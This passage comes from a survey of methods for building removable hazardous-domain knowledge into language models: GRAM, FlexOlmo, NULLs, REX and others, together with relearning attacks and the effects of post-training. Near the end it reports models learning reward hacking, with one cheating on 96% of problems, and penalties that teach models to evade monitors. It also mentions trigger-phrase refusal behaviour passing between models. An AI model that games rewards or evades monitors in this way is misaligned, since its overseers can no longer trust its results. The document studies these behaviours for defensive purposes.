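Here W is a frozen matrix, and B and A are two thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than W. Each domain gets its own pair, called an adapter, and the developer removes the domain by leaving its adapter off. When the labels are complete, the remaining model has never trained on hazardous text, so LoRA's design almost guarantees the same removal as filtering. The team gave each adapter as many weights as a GRAM module, and gave every method except filtering the same computing budget as one ordinary training run.

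These are the average compute ratios over the five profiles:

| Method | Models to store | General text | Retained domains | Removed domains | Removed domains after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 5 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Full fine-tuning performed about as well as GRAM and LoRA, but the developer has to store and run a complete model for every profile.

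Before relearning, MaxEnt had the lowest score on removed domains, below even the filtered model, which was never trained on text from those domains. This suggests that MaxEnt pushed the model into bad answers instead of removing the knowledge. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens per domain then raised MaxEnt's score to 0.91.

GRAM removed capabilities slightly less deeply than filtering did. The same fine-tuning raised the GRAM model to 0.63 and the filtered model to 0.58, and the error ranges don't overlap. This may be because the core was exposed to half of the hazardous batches, though the team didn't test that explanation at this size. Even matching filtering doesn't always mean strong protection. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that a filtered model with a billion parameters reached an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens.

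GRAM did better than filtering on retained domains. The team suggests that training on all four domains helped, since knowledge of one can improve performance on another. But LoRA did equally well with adapters whose training data each included only one removable domain, so transfer between domains can't be the whole explanation. Filtering's score on retained domains also varied a lot between runs.

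The averages are a poor guide to any single domain because scores differ widely between domains. In the profile that kept only virology, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. LoRA scored similarly, at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72. Lisp code has a distinctive notation that appears nowhere else in the training data, whereas a cybersecurity paper shares most of its language with the web text, code and general papers in the core's data. If each domain's score is about the same in every profile, the overall average of 0.54 implies that GRAM scored roughly 0.69 on virology with the virology module off, a much weaker effect than for Lisp.

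The team looked at where the loss increased in a few example sentences when the virology module was off. It increased most on specialised words such as "latency" and "viral" and barely changed on ordinary words. The team picked the sentences to illustrate the effect, so they don't measure it, but they fit the good scores on general text.

A module can also be partly on. When the team replaced its switch with a number between 0 and 1, the score on the module's domain rose steadily with that number, while the score on general text stayed at about 1. A developer could in principle give some customers partial access to a field. The experiment measured only how well the model predicts text, so it is unclear what partial access to virology, for example, would mean in practice.

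A 2026 conference abstract by Roland and colleagues reported that an earlier version of GRAM, tested on models of up to two billion parameters, preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the July version, LoRA with a carefully chosen mixture of training text performs about as well as GRAM. Because LoRA is also already a standard technique, developers who have complete labels and want one domain switched on at a time have little reason to prefer GRAM.

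### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues next trained GRAM, LoRA and filtered models at seven sizes. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter and kept the four removable domains at 1% of the amount of general text. Every model in this comparison kept virology, so the scores for removed domains are averages over Lisp, nuclear physics and cybersecurity. The team's summary, however, describes virology as the removed domain.

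| Parameters | GRAM, removed | Filtering, removed | GRAM, after relearning | Filtering, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 200 million | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM scored between 0.90 and 0.96 on general text, slightly below filtering at every size. LoRA removed capabilities marginally better than filtering throughout, but scored slightly lower on general text.

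According to the team, the trend is downward because small models spend most of their training learning how language works in general, which text on any subject can teach them. Larger models get further, and more of their later progress on nuclear physics comes from facts that only nuclear physics papers contain, so a filtered model misses that progress.

These results are encouraging for removal in large models, with two reservations. There was only one run each at two and five billion parameters, so the variation in those results is unknown. The relearning test also used about half a million tokens per domain at every size, which was about a fifth of what the smallest model's ordinary counterpart had seen of each domain, but only about a five-hundredth for the largest. Some of the improvement in the last two columns therefore comes from the attack becoming weaker relative to the model,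 and a real attacker could collect more papers.

Roland and colleagues caution that a compute ratio compares a model with an ordinary model of the same size, and that larger models remain better at the removed domains in absolute terms. The five-billion-parameter GRAM model scored 0.42, which means it did as well on those domains as an ordinary five-billion-parameter model trained on about 42 billion tokens. The 800-million-parameter model scored 0.49, which matches an ordinary model of its own size trained on about eight billion tokens. The larger model therefore still performs better on the removed domains, even though it lost a greater share of its potential.

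One result from these runs doesn't fit the trend. The five-billion-parameter GRAM model scored 1.51 on virology with its virology module on, compared with 1.01 for filtering. A score of 1.51 would mean that the model did as well as an ordinary model given one and a half times the training.

The team traces this to a change in the training software. Large runs compute gradients on several small batches, add them up and make a single update. In the GRAM runs below five billion parameters, the sum for a module could include gradients from general text, which diluted the little that the module learned from its own domain. The team had compensated by setting the auxiliary factor to 3 or 4. For the largest model, they fixed the problem by freezing the modules that a small batch wasn't supposed to train, but they left the factor high.

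A check at 200 million parameters supports this account. With the factor at 1, the fix alone raised GRAM's score on the retained domain from 0.75 to 1.11 and its score on general text from 0.94 to 0.99. The score on removed domains barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. So the 1.51 probably reflects a badly chosen setting and is weak evidence of how GRAM performs at scale, while the same model's removal score is probably reliable. A small software detail can easily weaken a module, which would be a serious problem if a developer discovered it only at the end of a very expensive run.

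### Sixteen profiles, six of them tested

Four modules that can each be on or off give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 profiles. Most have more than one module on, but GRAM never activates more than one at a time during training on labelled text. Whether several modules work together therefore needs to be tested, and the team tested one such case in the 800-million-parameter model.

| Modules on | Possible profiles | Profiles tested |
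|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 4 | 4 |
| Two | 6 | 0 |
| Three | 4 | 0 |
| Four | 1 | 1 |

With all four modules on, GRAM scored 0.95 on virology, compared with 0.99 when only the virology module was on. It scored 0.95 on cybersecurity, 0.96 on nuclear physics and 0.84 on Lisp. The score on general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90. The error ranges overlap, but the drop is large enough that the team's phrase "combine cleanly" seems slightly overstated.

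LoRA did much worse. Adding all four adapters together cut its score from 0.95 to 0.78 on virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 on general text. A laboratory that needed all four domains would therefore get a model that was worse at general text.

The ten untested profiles are pairs and triples of modules, and all lie between cases that worked. If modules interfere with one another, four should usually interfere more than two or three, so the pairs and triples will probably work too. But two modules might shift the core's signals in the same direction and cause a problem only when a third, which cancels the effect, is missing. Testing these profiles would require no further training, and a developer should do it before selling any of them.

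Nobody has a good explanation for GRAM's advantage here. In a 100-million-parameter model, swapping the module types, so that GRAM used low-rank adapters and the LoRA procedure used small MLPs, made little difference to the scores. How a module is trained therefore seems to matter more than its architecture. Core robustness is an obvious candidate explanation, because GRAM's core was trained to work alongside modules irrelevant to the text, while LoRA's frozen core was not. However, GRAM's core was trained with only one such module at a time, so this doesn't fully explain why it works with four.

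### Training with half the labels missing

In all these experiments, every batch had a correct label. In another experiment, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text, so the core learned from any hazardous text in it. With GRAM, every module was active while training on that half. The team also shrank each GRAM module to 1.25% of an ordinary MLP's width and the core to 95%. They then switched off everything except the core.

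| Method | General text | Removed domains | Removed domains after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

GRAM removed far more of the four domains than either alternative, with a small loss of general ability. This result is the clearest reason to choose it. The core received updates from every unlabelled hazardous document, as it did under filtering, but learned much less from them.

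GRAM's advantage shrinks from 0.25 to 0.09 after relearning. Most of the rise in GRAM's score, from 0.60 to 0.76, looks like new learning, which any method would allow, rather than the recovery of suppressed knowledge. In the scaling experiment, a filtered model of the same size with complete labels rose by the same amount, from 0.50 to 0.66, though the comparison is rough because that model had kept virology. The score for filtering with half the labels hardly changed because that model had already learned most of what the fine-tuning text could teach it.

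The team removed the labels at random and leaves systematic blind spots for future research.

### What remains untested

The largest GRAM model has five billion parameters, and the team has not tried the method in a production system. It has not been applied to any Claude model, and Anthropic says "we're not sure it ever will be". One practical difficulty is that the modules complicate the training software, as the trouble with summed gradients showed, and a leading developer may not want that complexity in its most expensive run.

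All the results are also based on loss. A model that predicts virology papers less well is probably worse at virology. But the loss on a paper averages thousands of easy words with a few that matter, so a developer can't tell from a compute ratio of 0.7 whether the model could still help somebody through a dangerous laboratory procedure.

Roland and colleagues consider entanglement a deeper problem, because it could make even perfect filtering useless. The scores of 0.65 and 0.76 on removed nuclear physics and cybersecurity leave this possibility open, since loss alone can't show whether they reflect only general language and harmless background or also some of the capability that the developer wanted to remove.

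A reader of the online post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge themselves or learn it from documents in the prompt. The reply was that it would, because an attacker would have to supply large amounts of virology text, and the developer could watch for that and step in. This seems right for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. It is less convincing for knowledge that a strong model can derive without such text, since the developer would have little to watch for.

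Monitoring does not help once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer could delete the hazardous modules before publication. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic mentioned this research as a possible way to make them safer. The deletion would have to withstand attackers with unlimited time and as much virology text as they could find, whereas the relearning tests on GRAM's dual-use domains used about half a million tokens per domain.

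## Separate experts, per-source neurons and external memory

GRAM suits a developer who trains a model from scratch, holds all the data in one place and wants to remove a few broad domains. But a hospital may be unable to share its records, a publisher may demand the removal of a single article, and a company may already own a finished model. Researchers have tried several other ways to build separation into a language model, but each lacks something that GRAM offers.

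### One expert for each domain

DEMix gives every domain its own expert. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models on eight kinds of text, including medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments. They replaced the MLP in every layer with eight expert MLPs, one for each kind. A document's label determined which expert processed it, and no other expert was trained on it. The attention parts and the embeddings were trained on all the text.

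Text from a user has no label, so the software works out how probable each domain is from the text so far, using Bayes' rule:

P(domain j | text) = P(text | expert j) · P(j) / Σₖ P(text | expert k) · P(k)

It then mixes the experts' outputs in these proportions. To remove a domain, the developer leaves its expert out of the mixture.

The team tested removal in a model with 512 million parameters. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is higher when prediction is worse. Removing a domain's expert raised average perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 of a model trained with the domain's data filtered out.

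It fell further short on medical papers, the domain nearest to virology, where the three figures were 12.4, 18.6 and 21.9. Deleting the expert raised loss about 71% as much as never training on the papers did. The rest of the medical knowledge is presumably in the shared weights. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that because of this sharing, removing an expert doesn't guarantee complete forgetting. They also measured only perplexity, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly the model would relearn medicine.

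### Experts trained by separate owners

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by freezing the shared weights before anyone trains an expert. It is designed for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. The team first trained an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner then takes a copy of this model and puts two experts in every layer, both starting as copies of the public model's MLP. The owner freezes one expert and the attention weights, and trains the other expert on private data.

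Every new expert learns to work alongside the same frozen public model, which makes experts from different owners fairly compatible. A version without this step averaged 38.8 on the team's tests, compared with 46.7 with it.

The router has to work without joint training too. FlexOlmo represents each expert by a list of numbers, which starts as the average embedding of some of the owner's documents and is then trained along with the expert. The router compares these lists with the current token and activates the experts that match best. Experts can then be combined by stacking their lists into one table. The final model has 37 billion parameters in total, with a public expert and seven others trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts.

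To remove a data set, the developer deletes its expert and the matching row of the table. None of the remaining weights learned from that data, so the design meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal for facts found only there, and no test is needed to confirm it. The one small exception is the router, which an optional last step tunes on public documents chosen because they resemble each owner's data. The public model also can't come to use an expert, in Parnas's sense, because its training ended before the expert existed.

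However, the guarantee covers only a data set, and the model may learn the same capability from other data. If the public web text contains virology, the public expert will have learned some of it, and deleting a virology expert won't change that. A developer would still have to filter the public text and deal with the labelling problems that involves.

When the team removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. But the public model, trained on web text without the documents classified as news, already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the complete model, so there was little to remove. Mathematics would be a better test, since the public model scored 8.2 and the complete model 48.5.

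Shi (2026), in *Breaking the Language Model Monolith*, reports that the Cancer AI Alliance is applying FlexOlmo to clinical records from several cancer centres, with no patient data leaving the centre it came from. FlexOlmo is better suited to data-ownership problems like this one than to dual-use knowledge.

### What separate training gives up

Unlike GRAM's core, which learned from some of the hazardous text, FlexOlmo's public model learns nothing from the private data, even when that data would be useful. The experts can't learn from one another either. A mathematics expert and a code expert never train on the same problem, so a task that needs both depends on the router to combine the two experts well.

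Shi and colleagues measured how much performance separate training loses, using a smaller version of FlexOlmo with four experts. A comparable MoE model trained jointly on all the same data averaged 51.5, compared with 47.8 for FlexOlmo. The gap was widest on programming, at 27.0 to 17.3. The joint model used twice as much computation, which probably accounts for some of its lead. With equal computation and half the data, it averaged 46.3. Separate training therefore looks practical, but it seems to lose some performance that joint training with extra computation can provide.

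The DEMix results suggest that broad domains lose most from having separate experts. In the largest models, giving each domain its own expert improved perplexity on computer science papers from 13.5 to 12.2 but worsened it on Reddit comments from 28.4 to 30.6. Reddit covers many subjects, so a model benefits from sharing what it learns there with other domains. Mixing the experts removed the loss on Reddit, but perplexity on news articles and web pages was still worse than in an ordinary model.

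Full-sized experts also need a lot of training text. Each FlexOlmo expert trained on 50 billion tokens, whereas the virology set for the 800-million-parameter GRAM model contained about 40 million. For a domain that small, the LoRA adapters described earlier apply the same idea with far fewer resources.

### Experts that group by subject on their own

DEMix and FlexOlmo both need someone to divide the text into domains, whereas EMO (Wang, Bhagia and Min, May 2026) needs only document boundaries.

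In an ordinary MoE model, every token chooses its own experts, and experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions or proper names, which occur in text on any subject. EMO makes all the tokens in a document choose from one pool. The router averages its preferences over the document's T tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages:

pool = the d experts with the largest (1/T) · Σₜ pₜ

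where pₜ is the router's set of probabilities for token t. Each token then activates eight experts from the pool. The team drew a new value of d at random for each document, anywhere from eight to all 127 available experts, so that the finished model would work with subsets of any size.

Under this rule, an expert that helps throughout a medical document is more useful than an expert in prepositions, which takes up a place in the pool but helps with only a few tokens. Once the router picks the medical expert for one document, that expert learns from it and becomes a better choice for the next medical document. A separate term in the loss encourages the model to use all its experts about equally across a large batch of documents, which stops one pool from serving every subject.

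The team trained a model with 14 billion parameters, one billion of them active for each token, on a trillion tokens. When the team grouped tokens by which experts the tokens activated, the groups matched subjects such as health and medicine, US politics, and film and music reviews. The complete model performed about as well as an ordinary MoE model. For a given subject, the team could delete three-quarters of the experts and lose about one percentage point of accuracy on that subject. The same reduction lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by more than ten points.

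This is close to the reverse of capability removal. It shows that a small group of experts is enough for biology. To remove biology, a developer needs to know that the other experts can't handle it on their own. They might be able to, since several groups could hold overlapping knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups for risky subjects such as biomedicine, but leave that for future work.

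Even if deleting a group worked, the groups might have the wrong boundaries. EMO forms them during training around whatever tends to appear together in documents, and the developer has no say in where the boundaries go. A hazard, however, is defined by what somebody could do with the knowledge. A group for health and medicine would contain nursing and nutrition along with virology, so deleting it would remove far too much, and might still leave some of the relevant laboratory techniques in a group for chemistry.

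### Moving a chosen domain into new experts

REX, a method published in October 2026, lets the developer choose the domain and works on MoE models that are already pretrained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied it to three open-weight models, including Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion parameters, seven times as many as the largest GRAM model.

REX first finds the experts that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for general text. It copies the top eight in each layer to make new, removable experts, and weakens the originals. Further training follows rules much like SGTM's. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. The old experts therefore gradually lose their hazardous knowledge. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the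 new experts and keep general tokens away from them.

Deleting the new experts leaves some of the knowledge in the model, partly because the attention weights are frozen throughout. The team therefore applies RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, to the remaining model.

Qwen3.5 originally scored 83.2% on the WMDP biology questions and 32.4% after the whole procedure (guessing would score 25%). Putting the new experts back raised the score to 80.8%, so a vetted laboratory would lose very little. The public model scored 77.2% on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, down from 82.4% for the original. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the exam's questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the decline, which is the usual sign of entanglement.

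The results for another of the models, Intern-S2, show that only part of this is removal. Deleting the new experts lowered its biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, whereas deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts left it at 78.9%, so the new experts did hold hazardous knowledge. But RMU, which mostly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, lowered the score further, to 29.6%. After the developer's post-training on 250 million tokens, the public version of Intern-S2 was back up to 55.0%. The corresponding score for Qwen3.5 was 42.8%, far below the 78.3% for a version treated with RMU alone.

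In that comparison, the team post-trained the REX model with its hazardous experts attached, then removed them again. The comparison therefore tests the developer's own procedure and provides little evidence about an attacker who fine-tunes the public model after the experts are gone. Still, REX is evidence that a developer may be able to add some separation late, in a model closer in size to commercial ones, although this separation looks weaker than separation built in from the start.

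### A set of neurons for every source

All these designs handle a small number of domains. A developer facing copyright or privacy claims may have to remove any one of millions of documents, and can't give each its own expert. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses this with models called NULLs, in which sources share neurons in different combinations.

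Each MLP has 500 backbone hidden units, which are active for all text, and 8,000 hidden units called sinks. Each source activates only 100 of the sinks. A pseudo-random number generator seeded with the source's name chooses these 100, so the same name always gives the same set and nobody has to store a list. Two sources share on average 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks.

Interference separates the two groups, without a gradient mask or labels identifying which facts are peculiar to a source. Suppose only one article gives the year a certain bridge opened. Whenever the model trains on that article, the backbone and the article's sinks both learn a little about the year. The backbone then trains on millions of other articles, which push its weights in other directions. Each sink is active for only one article in 80, so it keeps more of what it learned. Once the sinks predict the year well, the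 backbone has little left to learn, as in absorption. A fact that appears in many articles ends up in the backbone, because the backbone is active for all of them while each article activates different sinks.

The idea comes from the same three researchers' *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which used it to isolate memorised passages. The method needs the same set of sinks each time a passage repeats, and it isolated passages less well when half of the identifiers were wrong.

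For the main experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a source. They tested it with fill-in-the-blank questions and calculated a truth ratio:

truth ratio = likelihood of the correct answer / average likelihood of plausible wrong answers

The model counts as knowing a fact if the ratio for that fact is above 1. Removing an article meant activating the sinks of the most similar other article instead. Ratios for facts found only in the removed article mostly collapsed towards zero, while those for facts shared with other articles barely changed. Some facts from the removed article survived, but a model retrained without the article could also work those out. Two post-hoc unlearning methods damaged shared facts about as fast as they removed the facts found only in the article.

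The second experiment removed a larger source, the seven Harry Potter books. The team trained another one-billion-parameter model on web text, sorted by topic into 5,000 clusters, and on the books, which formed one more cluster. With the books' sinks off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model never trained on them. Given the first words of the series, about Mr and Mrs Dursley of Privet Drive, it generated text about a city council meeting.

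They then fine-tuned the model on part of the books and measured its loss on the rest. It relearned at nearly the same rate as the model that had never seen them, whereas fine-tuning undid NPO, a post-hoc method, within ten steps. Prompts optimised to extract the text worked no better on it than on the retrained model. These results are strong evidence of removal for a single source. The design did not measurably lower scores on four general benchmarks.

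In the tests, the researchers knew which article each question came from and could activate the right sinks, but a model answering the public would have to guess the source from the question.

The other difficulty is that, in a model with published weights, switching off a set of sinks leaves their weights in place, so anyone who knows the article's title could generate the set and switch it back on. The developer can permanently set those weights to zero, but each sink is also used by about 75,000 other articles. Zeroing one article's sinks removes about 1.25% of every other article's sinks, and after 55 articles about half the pool would be gone. Permanent deletion therefore suits occasional requests, or a model with far fewer sources.

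### Sources and capabilities

NULLs are good at removing a single article because they put repeated knowledge in the backbone, but this also makes them poorly suited to removing virology. Thousands of papers repeat the main facts and methods of virology, so that knowledge goes into the backbone and remains there when any paper is removed. Even if a developer switched off the sinks of every virology paper in the collection, the model would keep what those papers have in common, which is probably most of the capability.

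Treating all virology as one source would help, because every virology paper would then activate the same sinks. Knowledge found throughout virology but rarely elsewhere should then be stored in them, as happened with Harry Potter. But the developer would again need labels for the whole domain. If the labels split virology across several clusters, the knowledge those clusters shared would tend to move to the backbone. The Harry Potter books are also an easy case, because few other texts mention Hogwarts, while virology shares its vocabulary with immunology and genetics.

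Ghosal and colleagues say that handling requests that don't match a source defined before training is an open problem. NULLs would work best for a hazard with a single source, such as an unusually dangerous protocol described in only one paper.

### Facts in a database

The remaining approach keeps facts out of the weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, train a model to look facts up in a database. Each entry links an entity and a relation to a value, for example

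(Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769

The team used GPT-4o to mark such facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model to mark them in a three-billion-token Wikipedia collection. This produced 54.6 million entries. In the marked text, a lookup comes just before each fact. The training loss skips the values that come back from the database:

L = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(token t | earlier tokens)

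where mₜ is 0 for a returned value and 1 for everything else. The model learns to ask for Napoleon's birth date and gets no reward for memorising it. When it writes, it pauses at each lookup, receives the value and continues.

Removing a fact means deleting its entry, without changing the weights. The team tested this on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 fictional authors, by deleting the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test did not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never learned about those authors, and the model's other abilities did not decline. Lookups also make small models more accurate. In biographies written by a 382-million-parameter model with lookups, 31.9% of the factual claims were correct, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size.

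With real facts, the separation is much less complete. When the team disconnected the database, the same model still completed 38.5% of short factual statements correctly, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. In biographies, 12.8% of its claims were correct, slightly below the ordinary model's 14.0%. The model may have guessed some of these answers, for example by inferring a person's native language from their name. But it also learns normally from any fact the marking missed, so this design has the same weakness as an imperfect filter. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights.

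### Which hazards are facts

A database can hold single values such as a customer's address, a password or the version of a program that contains a known flaw. The developer can give different customers access to different entries. The developer can also log lookups, which would make an attempt to collect restricted facts easier to notice.

Finding an unreported software flaw is a skill that draws on a general understanding of how programs work, and no memory entry contains it. Most of offensive cybersecurity depends on such skills. Virology is more mixed. The name of a receptor is a fact, but working out why a cell culture keeps dying takes judgement that a model develops from many examples. A laboratory protocol falls in between, since it consists of facts whose order and conditions matter, and it doesn't fit neatly into entity-relation pairs. Zhao and colleagues describe extending the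 approach to broader kinds of knowledge as an open challenge.

Deleting an entry also protects only against people who can't get the fact elsewhere. A model trained to rely on lookups could presumably use facts from an attacker's own database, just as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models can use facts supplied to them. The approach is therefore best for private information. Deleting published hazardous information makes it less convenient to get, but the model keeps the ability to use it.

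### Choosing among the designs

Gradient routing has the best evidence when a developer wants to be able to remove a few hazardous domains that many documents cover. GRAM, built by Roland and colleagues, also avoids the risk that a learned router sends a hazardous request to the wrong part of the model. FlexOlmo is the better choice when the sensitive material sits in its own data set and the owner wants a guarantee. NULLs suit takedown requests for individual documents, and a database suits private records that change often. A developer could in principle combine these methods, for instance by adding a database of customer records to a model with a removable virology module.

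| Design | Removable units | Labels needed | Joint learning | Evidence of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEMix | 8 domains | A domain for every document | In attention and embeddings only | Near filtering on average, weaker for medicine; relearning not measured |
| FlexOlmo | 7 data sets | Separate data sets | None after the public model | Guaranteed for the data set, but not for the capability |
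| EMO | Groups among 127 experts | None | Yes | Proposed only |
| REX | 1 domain per model | Samples of hazardous and general text | Yes, in the original pretraining | Low test scores, partly from RMU; partial recovery after post-training |
| NULLs | About 6 million articles | A source for every document | Yes, in the backbone | Matches retraining, including one relearning test, at 1 billion parameters |
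| Limited Memory Language Models | 54.6 million facts | Automatic marking of facts | Yes, except for the marked values | Good for fictional authors; many real facts stay in the weights |
| Gradient routing (GRAM) | 4 dual-use domains, or 20 story topics | A domain for at least part of the text | Yes, to a degree the developer sets | Close to filtering after relearning, up to 5 billion parameters |

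## Keeping the separation through post-training

All the removal results for GRAM and SGTM come from models that have only been pretrained, which continue text but don't reliably follow instructions. A developer has to post-train such a model before selling it, and post-training may undo the separation. Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation in their models.

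Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example requests and good answers. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both stages normally update the whole network, without masks.

### Changes to the shared weights

If the developer leaves the virology module on while teaching the model to answer biology questions, the core may come to rely on the module, which would make the public version worse at biology. If some of the examples are about virology, the core may also learn virology. Both effects follow from the update rule, but nobody has measured either in a model whose modules were created during pretraining. The closest evidence is from REX, where post-training restored about half of the biology score that one public version had lost, though unlearning caused part of that loss.

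Studies of ordinary models show that post-training can badly damage existing abilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics that updated all the weights cut a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME competition from 0.458 to 0.222 in its step-by-step "thinking" mode. A model trained through LoRA adapters scored 0.467. *What Broke & Why* attributes the drop to changes in the embeddings and output layer, which the adapters left alone, but the two runs also used different numerical precision. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) found that whether an ability survives depends strongly on the subject of the later training. Fine-tuning on biology is therefore probably riskier for a virology boundary than fine-tuning on poetry.

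Harmless fine-tuning can also undo post-hoc unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that text with a similar sentence structure can be enough, even on a different topic. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that forgetting under RMU weakened rapidly as later fine-tuning continued. Deleting a module should leave much less to restore, but Shilov and colleagues saw signs that a little of their removal was superficial, and ordinary post-training might reverse that part.

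### Examples written by a more capable model

Developers often train one model on another's output, which is called distillation. If the complete model writes training examples for the core while its virology module is on, the core may learn some virology from them. A filter can catch answers that mention viruses, but knowledge that passes through text about something else is harder to guard against.

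In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) measured this in models of up to four billion parameters. They fine-tuned teacher models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, then trained student models on the teachers' responses to unrelated everyday instructions. The students' average GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 31.1%. Students trained only on number sequences written by the teachers reached 29.4%.

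The team checked one student against a teacher that had never trained on GPQA. With everyday text, the GPQA teacher produced a gain of 5.1 points and the other teacher produced none. With number sequences, the gains were 3.5 and 2.0 points, a difference of only three questions on a 198-question test. The evidence for transfer is therefore reasonable for everyday text but weak for numbers. The GPQA teachers had also trained on the test questions themselves, so the students may have picked up specific answers more than scientific skill.

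Some properties hardly transferred through text. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger phrase. Students trained on those teachers' text refused about 1% of triggered requests, while students that learned to match the teachers' full next-token probabilities on everyday prompts refused 57.5% on average. Virology knowledge may transfer like the triggered refusals, since it mainly affects answers about virology, but nobody has tested this with a removable module.

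A core that learns from its own complete model may be especially likely to pick up knowledge it is meant to lack. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used number sequences to pass a preference for an animal from one small model to another. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and data order, only 19% of students did, typically by less than one point. The study tested preferences, so it only suggests that knowledge might follow the same pattern.

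Even a small amount of unwanted training data can affect a model's behavior later in post-training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which involved cheating. The models rarely cheated after fine-tuning, but several started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one eventually cheated on 96% of problems. A model that passes a removal test after fine-tuning could similarly fail it after reinforcement learning.

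### Why the shared layers can't all stay frozen

Freezing the core would prevent most of these problems. It worked for FlexOlmo in pretraining, but *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) found that it doesn't work for post-training.

The team started with a seven-billion-parameter chat model and trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on a test of calling software functions, barely higher than the 19.6 scored by a model without tool-use training. Tool calls use special tokens that the model had never been trained on, and the score rose to 46.4 once the team unfroze the embeddings and output layer. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward did not improve while the shared layers were frozen, so the team unfroze all of them for that stage.

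Each expert then had its own version of the shared layers. The team averaged these versions, combined the experts in one model and trained only the router. The merged model scored 56.2 on mathematics, compared with 55.8 for the mathematics expert alone. Its overall score was 49.1. A single model post-trained on all the data scored 47.8 overall, and one that also repeated an earlier stage of training scored 50.5.

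Averaging is a problem for removal. If s₀ stands for the original shared weights and Δ for the change each domain made to them, the merged model has

shared weights = s₀ + (Δ_math + Δ_code + Δ_tools + Δ_safety) / 4

Deleting the mathematics expert leaves a quarter of Δ_math in the model. That may be too little to solve problems but enough to speed up relearning. A developer who has kept the separate versions can remove this remainder by averaging the other three and retraining the router, which needed only 5% of the fine-tuning data.

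The study comes close to testing this, because the team also built the model up one expert at a time. With only the mathematics and code experts merged, the model scored 19.9 on tool use, and adding the tool-use expert raised the score to 45.8. But with this approach, each capability profile would need its own shared weights, so the developer would lose much of the benefit of a single model.

The safety scores show another way a skill can end up outside its expert. Before the team added the safety expert, the merged model scored 74.9 on safety, up from 51.3 for the original model. Most of that gain probably came from the general chat data in every expert's fine-tuning mix. The mathematics expert scored 72.7 on safety when trained with that data and 43.2 without it. General post-training data could put virology into the core in the same way, so it needs to be labeled as carefully as pretraining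 text.

### GRAFT

Developers can also create a separation during post-training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* introduces GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), a method for removing reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Developers can penalise cheating that a monitor detects, but every monitor misses some kinds, and the penalty can teach the model to use those instead.

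GRAFT freezes a pretrained model and adds two small sets of hidden units to every MLP. The retain adapter is meant to learn the task and the forget adapter is meant to learn the cheating. The monitor determines which of them learns from each answer:

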